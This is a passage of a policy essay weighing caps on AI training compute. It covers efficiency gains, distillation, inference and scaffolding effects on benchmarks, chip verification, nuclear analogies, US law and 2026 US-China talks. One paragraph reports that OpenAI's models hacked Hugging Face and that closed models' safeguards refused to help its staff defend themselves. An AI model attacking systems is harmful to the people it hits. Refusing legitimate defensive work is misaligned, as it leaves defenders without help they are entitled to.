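Supporters of a cap would lower it as methods improve, and MIRI's draft agreement allows for this. How well this would work depends heavily on how fast methods actually improve. Suppose regulators start with a cap of 10^24 FLOP and want to keep the permitted level of ability constant for three years. The last column assumes that an H100 runs at 40 per cent of its rated speed.

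| Improvement per year | A fixed cap allows ten times as much after | Cap needed after three years | Time for one H100 to reach that cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 4.9 years | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 19 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 10^21 FLOP | 29 days |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP | 3 hours |

If the cap fell threefold a year, regulators could still concentrate on clusters of chips. If it fell tenfold a year, it would reach MIRI's present monitoring threshold after two years, and a year later anyone with a single chip could exceed it within a month. Regulators would then be policing students and hobbyists. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) supports a compute cap but concedes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

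For this reason Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks governments would also have to restrict research to restrain AI for more than a few months. MIRI likewise says that compute tracks ability reasonably well "especially when algorithmic progress is restricted". This is a large concession, because the cap then stays accurate only if a separate ban on certain kinds of research succeeds.

Such a ban would be far more intrusive than counting chips. Barnett suggests keeping track of AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. The ban would also have to cover data, which Ho thinks accounts for most of the recent gains. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024. Much of what such companies do is ordinary editing and checking, so an inspector would have trouble saying which improvements to a dataset were illegal.

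Restrictions on people would also achieve less if AI systems did the research. AI already seems to be speeding up programming at OpenAI. Epoch AI found that contributors to the company's coding tool merged very-high-effort code on about 8 per cent of working days in spring 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. MIRI's agreement would let people keep using existing models, including for this kind of work unless inspectors could detect it.

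*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some support to compute caps, because it finds that many efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run. In its experiments, the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If new methods also need large training runs to produce large gains, a cap would slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of compute.

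But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the larger figures in the paper come from extending the trend to about 10^23. That is a tenth of MIRI's cap, so developers under the cap could still use every gain the paper describes and would miss only improvements that appear in runs above it. The paper also attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the single change from LSTMs to Transformers. If the next large gain also comes from one invention, a schedule that lowers the cap by a set amount each year could be too strict for years and then suddenly much too lax.

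### Training on a larger model's answers

Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. They put many questions to the large model, record its answers and train the small model to reproduce them. This takes much less compute than teaching the small model the same abilities from raw text, because the answers draw on what the large model has already learned.

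An early example was DistilBERT, a compressed copy of the 2018 language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 per cent of BERT's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute. If the same ratio held today, a developer could copy most of the ability of a 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP model without exceeding a cap of 10^24. The ratio may not hold, since BERT was tiny by current standards and did much simpler tasks.

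Regulators could respond by adding the large model's training compute to the small one's total. That would be accurate when a company distils its own model, and regulators could confirm it from the company's records. In other cases, the rule would soon cover too many models. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models, so almost any new model learns something from a larger one. A strict rule would put a university's small language model over the cap because of the web pages in its training data.

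Distillation weakens a cap less than better algorithms do, because someone must first train the large model being copied. A commenter on MIRI's analysis argued for this reason that rapid catch-up would be less worrying if it came mostly from distillation. Under a cap that stopped all larger training runs, small models could catch up with the best existing ones but would have nothing better to copy. The cap would not stop existing abilities from spreading, but that is a serious problem only if existing models are already dangerous.

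### Computation after the main training run

Post-training can add a lot of ability for little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training. The longer post-training that produces "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, takes more, but Epoch AI reports that it improved results on some tests as much as the invention of the Transformer did.

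Supporters of compute caps can give a good answer here, which is to count post-training compute too. It uses the same chips as the main run and is measured in the same unit, FLOP. A separate limit for post-training, like the one MIRI proposes, works better than a combined total, because an operation spent on post-training can add much more ability than one spent on the main run. In a combined total, 10^23 FLOP of post-training would add only 10% to a main run of 10^24 FLOP.

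Counting every adaptation would be a burden, since companies and hobbyists make them constantly. A threshold can exempt the small ones, but some of those may matter. Under MIRI's draft, monitoring would begin at 10^22 FLOP, which is 1 per cent of a 10^24 FLOP run, so most fine-tuning of a model at the cap would not be monitored.

Inference compute is harder to limit. A model can often solve a harder problem by reasoning for longer or by making several attempts and picking the best, neither of which adds to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing laws with compute thresholds and found that none imposes any duty related to inference.

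The effect can be large. ARC-AGI-3, a newer test from ARC Prize, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the foundation's standard set-up, the model scored 17.5 per cent at low thinking effort, 38.6 at medium and 62.7 at the maximum.

These results do not show that ability simply rises with inference compute. With reasoning turned off, the model scored 35.2 per cent, twice its score at low effort. The test cost about $48,000 to run at medium effort but $26,000 at maximum effort. If cost is a fair guide to computation, the model did better at maximum effort than at medium while using less compute, perhaps because it made fewer useless moves.

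Barnett replies that if dangerous amounts of inference need a lot of hardware, they may be possible only in large data centres that inspectors already watch. Those inspections would cover someone running thousands of copies at once but not someone running a single copy, since a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Aguirre's proposed limit on running speed, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, would not affect that user either.

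Governments could also monitor what people do with AI on small clusters, but that would mean watching ordinary businesses at work. Barnett considers this much harder than restricting training and concludes that governments should prevent anyone from training a dangerous model. The argument is sound, but it requires a training cap low enough to allow for the capability that inference might later add, and nobody knows how much that is.

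### The software around a model

Some improvements need no extra compute. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026 with the standard set-up and 100 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon improved from 49.8 to 97.5 per cent in the same way. ARC Prize lists the higher scores in its own table.

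Between moves, the standard set-up lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations to fit in its memory. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize found that the adapted set-up raised the best score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent and cut the cost from $26,000 to $19,000. A regulator who counted every operation, in training and in use, would have seen the model get cheaper to run as its score rose.

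In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar jump for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, with no change to the model itself.

Outsiders can write such software as well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around an open model. The system tested its guesses about each game and kept files of the rules it had confirmed or ruled out. Running on one chip for nine hours, it scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 competition. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8 per cent in ARC Prize's testing. The two played different games, and Frieder also compressed the open model and trained it further, so software explains only part of the gap.

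Supporters of compute caps can fairly reply that software does not create ability from nothing. GPT-6.2 Astra could presumably have solved all the games from the start, but the standard set-up kept it from doing so. Training may still determine the most a model can do with the best software around it. In that case, regulators should test models with the best software available before choosing a cap, and then set it lower than the results alone would justify, to allow for better software later.

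That margin is the only practical answer, because a program that saves notes and feeds them back to a model is ordinary code, and governments could not restrict it without restricting much of the software industry. The margin also restricts developers whose models would have been harmless, since each allowance for future software, inference or algorithms pushes the cap further below the level where danger is likely to begin.

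### Small models with one purpose

Most of a general-purpose model's training has nothing to do with any particular danger. A model trained only on protein or DNA sequences does not need to learn poetry or French history, so it might become dangerous at a much smaller scale. Biden's executive order allowed for this by setting a much lower reporting threshold for biological models.

Specialisation saves compute in other fields. Faisal reports that a model with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 competition's public leaderboard. Nvidia's far larger Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9 per cent in ARC Prize's tests, which used a different set of puzzles. These results show that size can be a poor predictor of performance at one task, but they prove nothing about biology, where a model's output also has to work in a living cell.

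A lower compute cap for biological models would catch some dangerous projects, but it would also catch research on vaccines and inherited diseases, which uses the same data and methods. In its draft, MIRI invites exemptions for medical technology, and the developer of a risky biological model could easily apply for one. The cap would determine only which models officials reviewed. They would still have to judge what each model was for and what else it might do, and they would face the same disputes as NIH over gain-of-function research.

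### How much delay a cap could buy

Some of these weaknesses matter less if the aim is to delay dangerous AI rather than prevent it permanently. Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous once they match what today's methods would produce with a thousand times the current maximum training compute. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the combined gain is 15-fold a year, and developers reach that point in about two and a half years. If compute were frozen at its current level, reaching it through efficiency gains alone would take a little over six years.

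If efficiency improves tenfold a year, developers reach the same point in three years with a freeze and 1.8 years without one, a delay of only 14 months. The delay might be longer if efficiency depends on scale, and a cap set far below current models would also lengthen it. Whether a year or two of delay justifies the restrictions depends on how governments use the time, as was true of the year of warning that the limits on Iran's centrifuges provided.

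Training compute is a better guide to danger than the volume of a virus sample, which indicates almost nothing about the epidemic the sample could start. It is more like the number of missile launchers in an arsenal, from which analysts could learn something, but less and less as each missile carried more warheads. A cap on training compute would likewise restrain something real, but less so as developers got more out of each operation.

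Once a dangerous model exists, it is less like a missile and more like the virus, because anyone with a copy can make more. The files for the largest open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, which fits on a cheap portable drive. At that point, the size of the original training run no longer limits the harm.

The missile comparison also overstates the case for compute caps in one respect. Negotiators who knew a missile's throw-weight, the payload it could lift, could calculate the most warheads it might ever carry. No similar limit is known for how much capability a developer can get from 10^24 FLOP.

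## Whether a compute cap could be agreed, checked and enforced

The United States and the Soviet Union kept to their 1972 freeze on missile launchers even though launchers were a poor measure of danger. Satellites could count the silos, only two countries had to agree, and neither had to give up much. A cap on training compute would probably be harder to check, need agreement from more parties, and require them to give up more. How much harder it would be depends on how low the cap is and on whether one government imposes it or several agree to it.

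### What outsiders can see

A government that wanted to count the world's AI chips could start with the records of a few companies, which would show roughly how many chips exist and who first bought them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Nvidia dominates chip design. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, accept that the supply chain is this concentrated, although they oppose nuclear-style controls on AI.

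Large data centres are also hard to hide. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and electricity suppliers know how much power a site draws. Small sites are much harder to detect in these ways. The figures below assume that H100s run for a year at 40 per cent of their rated speed, and that each chip and its cooling together use 1.4 kilowatts.

| Secret training run | H100s needed to finish in a year | Power |
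|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 110 kilowatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 1.1 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 11 megawatts |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 110 megawatts |

A site that could reach 10^27 FLOP in a year, the cap Aguirre proposed, would use as much electricity as about 90,000 American homes. A site that could reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would need only a few server racks and would draw less power than some electric-car chargers.

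A secret run just above MIRI's cap might not matter much, because people would still be using older models trained with hundreds of times as much compute. American officials in the 1970s similarly thought the Soviet Union would gain little from a single oversized nuclear test. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP would be more worrying, but it would need 8,000 chips, which are much harder to hide than the 80 needed for a run just above the cap. These points are reassuring only if nobody secretly develops much better training methods.

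Outsiders cannot see what a chip is computing. The same H100 chip can run an existing model for customers and train a new one on the same day, and its power use mostly shows how hard it is working. Traffic between chips is a better clue, because thousands of chips constantly exchange updates in a large training run, while running a model for customers usually takes only a small group.

Post-training makes that clue less reliable. To improve a model's reasoning, developers often have it produce huge numbers of practice answers and then adjust it to favour the good ones. Most of that work looks like ordinary use of the model, so MIRI's separate limit on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, might be the hardest of its limits to check.

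### Registers, inspections and chips that report on themselves

Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity data, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and tracking new chips from the factory. No international register of these chips exists, although manufacturers and export-control officials hold parts of the information.

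A register would have to be extremely accurate to enforce a low cap. If it listed a million chips, missing 80 would be an error of 0.008 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn point to reports of Nvidia chips being smuggled into China on a large scale, despite American export controls. China would have more reason to help stop smuggling under a treaty it had signed, but smugglers could still sell to anyone who wanted unregistered chips.

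Software could also help to verify where chips are. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built, but not yet released, optional software that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it replies to a server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This could reveal that a chip had been moved to another continent, but not what it was being used for there.

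Checking that is the job of inspectors, and no treaty yet lets them into AI data centres. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. An inspector could later ask the developer to show which training run produced the snapshot, and repeat parts of the run to check the answer. Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a fraction p of a site's chips took part in secret training and inspectors examined n chips at random:

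chance of examining at least one of them = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips were training a secret model, inspectors would have to examine about 300 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. If only 80 were, inspectors would have to examine about 3,700 for the same chance.

This method of verification works only if the chips' records are accurate. An H100 can already produce a signed statement about the built-in software it is running, which helps customers trust a rented machine. But the statement does not show whether the chip is training a model. A treaty would also need stronger protection against tampering, because the chip's owner might be a government with a laboratory and many engineers trying to fake the records. Scher and colleagues want treaty members to develop tamper-resistant hardware for this purpose. This would be the most convenient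 method of verification, but it still needs research, so they would give inspectors continuous physical access until it works.

Each government would also have to trust that the other had not put spying equipment in the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips could be tracked or switched off remotely. Nvidia denied that they could. Inspectors would raise similar fears, because the same data centre may serve banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security, and it is unusually severe for a technology with so many uses.

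### Comparing declared computation with what was possible

Inspectors who know how many chips a site has can calculate the most computation it could have done, then ask the owner to account for it. For 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed:

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second × one year ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

A cheat would have to disguise about four-fifths of the site's work for the year to break a cap of 10^27 FLOP, whereas with a cap of 10^24, an unexplained gap of 1 per cent would leave room for 13 training runs at the limit. No company's records of customer use are likely to be accurate to within 1 per cent, so this method works much better for a high cap than for a low one.

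A developer evading the cap could also spread training over many small sites. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of text, using computers on three continents. By the usual formula, that took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 6 per cent of MIRI's cap and six times the level at which its monitoring would begin. The sites need to exchange data, and investigators might notice the traffic. But the methods that make such training practical reduce that traffic, which makes the training harder to detect.

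### If a country expelled the inspectors

MIRI's proposed agreement would leave companies' chips running in monitored data centres. If a government threw out the inspectors, it could use 100,000 H100s to perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The 2015 limits on Iran gave around a year of warning because Iran had dismantled most of its centrifuges. A compute agreement that left the chips in place would give much less warning, although a country would still need the data and methods to make good use of the chips.

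Governments could get more warning of a breach by destroying chips, keeping groups of chips on separate networks, or fitting chips with hardware that stops them from training large models. Destroying chips would also take away computing power that people use, and the hardware for blocking large training runs does not exist yet.

Scher and colleagues would begin with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for countries outside the agreement. If one of those countries seemed to be building superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, then take stronger measures to disrupt the project. The recent bombing of Iran's nuclear sites shows a risk of that last step, because it left inspectors knowing less about what remained.

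These penalties would be much less useful against the United States or China. If one of them broke the agreement, the other's main response would be to resume its own large training runs. The threat of retaliation may have helped protect the limit on nuclear tests, and it could work here if a head start of a few months were worth little. If the first country to build superintelligence gained a lasting advantage, retaliation would come too late. The people most worried about superintelligence therefore need the strictest verification.

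### Whether chips resemble enriched uranium

Many proposals for verifying AI agreements borrow from nuclear inspection, with chips in place of uranium. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of American law, Mark and Scher (2025) say chips may be "the fissile material of the future". Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, think the comparison is misleading.

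They argue that governments can control nuclear weapons because nobody can make one without plutonium or enriched uranium, while AI has no ingredient as easy to withhold. Chips come closest, but Chinese companies may learn to make the best ones, and slightly worse chips are spreading quickly. They add that better algorithms reduce the need for chips and that anyone with a trained model's files can copy it.

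Their comparison underrates chips a little as a point of control. Uranium ore is about as common in the earth's crust as tin, but most countries lack the means to enrich it. A chip factory is therefore more like an enrichment plant than a uranium mine. About a dozen countries can enrich uranium, whereas a single company dominates the production of advanced chips, so the bottleneck in chips is arguably tighter at present.

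A register based on Taiwanese and American companies' records will miss a growing share of the world's chips if China catches up in chipmaking. The United States lets China buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, but nothing better. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was probably many years behind, though he had an obvious interest in saying that the controls were working.

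A more serious problem for the analogy is that AI models, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied and downloaded. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he told the UN Security Council in September that when OpenAI's models hacked his company, the safeguards in closed American models prevented his staff from using them to fight back. The staff used a downloadable Chinese model instead. A cap on training would leave such models available to attackers as well as defenders, and would stop anyone from legally training a larger replacement.

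Horowitz and Kahn also argue that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more useful gradually. If so, a cap would actually be easier to verify, because a small violation would bring only a small advantage. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception but call the idea ambiguous and unproven, whereas for MIRI superintelligence is the main reason to have a cap.

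The two sides partly agree. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can buy time before competitors catch up, and Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring will get harder if chipmaking spreads. Uranium restrictions are a reasonable model for a temporary limit while a few companies still control chip production, but a poor one for permanently keeping AI from most countries. Horowitz and Kahn would rather put the effort into standards like those for medicines and civil aviation.

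### What a low cap would take away

The limits on American reactors and on nuclear tests interfered little with existing plans, but MIRI's cap is far below the size of the models companies already train. Companies could still run their existing models, so their chips would keep some value, but they could not train the better models they are counting on to repay their investment.

Some companies would lose less than others under a cap. A firm that had the best model would no longer have to worry about a competitor training a better one, while a newcomer could never catch up. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Security Council that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to build systems for verifying each other's commitments. Both statements suggest that some leading companies might accept limits that also applied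 to their competitors, though neither man was endorsing a compute cap.

Under a compute cap, the United States would give up some of the advantage it gets from having the strongest AI companies. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China would object that freezing both countries' models at current sizes would leave American companies with the better ones.

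An obvious bargain would be for the United States to let China buy better chips for running existing models, and for China to keep those chips in monitored data centres and allow inspections. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi Jinping's main requests in September. Scher and colleagues propose offering other countries security and access to computing for permitted uses.

Like the Iran agreement, this would trade limits for economic benefits, but the benefits would be much harder to take back. The United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, but it could not easily recover a million chips from China. It would therefore want to deliver them gradually, perhaps with hardware that prevented large training runs, and China would want assurance that deliveries would continue under the next president. American policy has recently moved the other way, and on 16 November the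 Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

A higher cap, set slightly above the largest existing models, would require companies to give up only future growth, as reactor manufacturers did. It would be easier to agree on and to check, but MIRI would consider it too dangerous.

### A licence from one government

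A single government could cap its own industry without negotiating with anyone. The Atomic Energy Commission could refuse applications for large reactors because Congress had already required a permit to build one. American law does not require a permit to train an AI model.

Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to create a compute cap. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic or political importance, so an agency could not simply reinterpret an old law to cover AI. Emergency powers might let a president restrict dangerous AI in a crisis, but they would be a weak basis for a lasting cap.

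A licensing law would have precedents in aviation and nuclear power. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then its production, and nuclear regulators also licensed reactors in two steps. Companies would be entitled to fair procedures, and Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to state exactly when a developer gains a right to proceed. They also worry that agencies make rules too slowly for AI. Congress could instead write the compute cap into the law itself, which would be quicker at first but would make the cap harder to change.

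The First Amendment's protection of free speech is a bigger obstacle to some rules than to others. In the 1990s the researcher Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required an arms-export licence to publish his encryption program. A federal court agreed that software could be a form of speech, but the case never produced a binding precedent. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects AI algorithms but not a trained model's parameters, and that it does not cover hardware. They expect courts to accept a licensing scheme with proper procedures.

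Restrictions on research would be much harder to defend in court. Courts presume that an order forbidding publication is unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The Atomic Energy Act does let the government classify nuclear research, but AI researchers could argue that the danger from their work is much less certain. Scher's doubts on this point are more credible because he helped write MIRI's treaty and favours strict limits. They also point to a weakness in the domestic route, because the research ban that would keep a cap from going out of date is the part most likely to fail in court.

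The other problem is competition from abroad. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, developers elsewhere would catch up in a couple of years unless the two countries stopped them too. American companies might also move their training overseas, although the American government has some power to prevent this by controlling chips and who may rent them.

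Six months is a small gain from a cap that might severely damage a country's most valuable companies. A domestic licence makes more sense with a high cap, or as preparation for a treaty. The US government would need a similar law to make American companies obey an international limit, and it could gain experience in counting compute at home before it had to inspect other countries' compute.

### What governments agreed in 2026

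The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the wider economic talks as "candid, in-depth and constructive".

A few days later Trump and Xi met in Washington. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Xi said AI development should always remain under human control. The White House then announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on what it now calls "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel.

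The US and China have agreed to a "super intelligence" dialogue and an incident channel. Neither government has explained which incidents the channel covers. Some people compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

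Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this would work.

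None of these steps limits the size of a model, and Trump has been hostile to strict rules. At the Shenzhen summit he told other leaders that AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* and Kommersant report the phrase as "globalist regulation".

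If the president opposes only globalist regulation, he could still accept an American licensing law or a deal with China alone. But in the pool's and Anadolu's versions, he also rejected anything meant to "control" the technology, which seems to include a cap.

A communication channel can come well before an arms agreement or lead to none. The Cold War hotline opened in 1963, nine years before the first limit on missile launchers. The new dialogue could still help prepare for a cap. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear test at each other's sites before their governments had ratified the limit on such tests. Scientists from the countries in the new dialogue could similarly try to detect a training run in each other's data centres without first agreeing on a cap.

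Other countries want to move faster. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Earlier that month, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promise to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but that the agreement sets no common limits on risk. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

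China has been building its own coalition, and in July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. A cap that let American companies keep their largest models but stopped everyone else from training similar ones would invite that complaint.

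Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs among the issues still unresolved. The United States, which is hosting, has asked the G20 not to govern AI.
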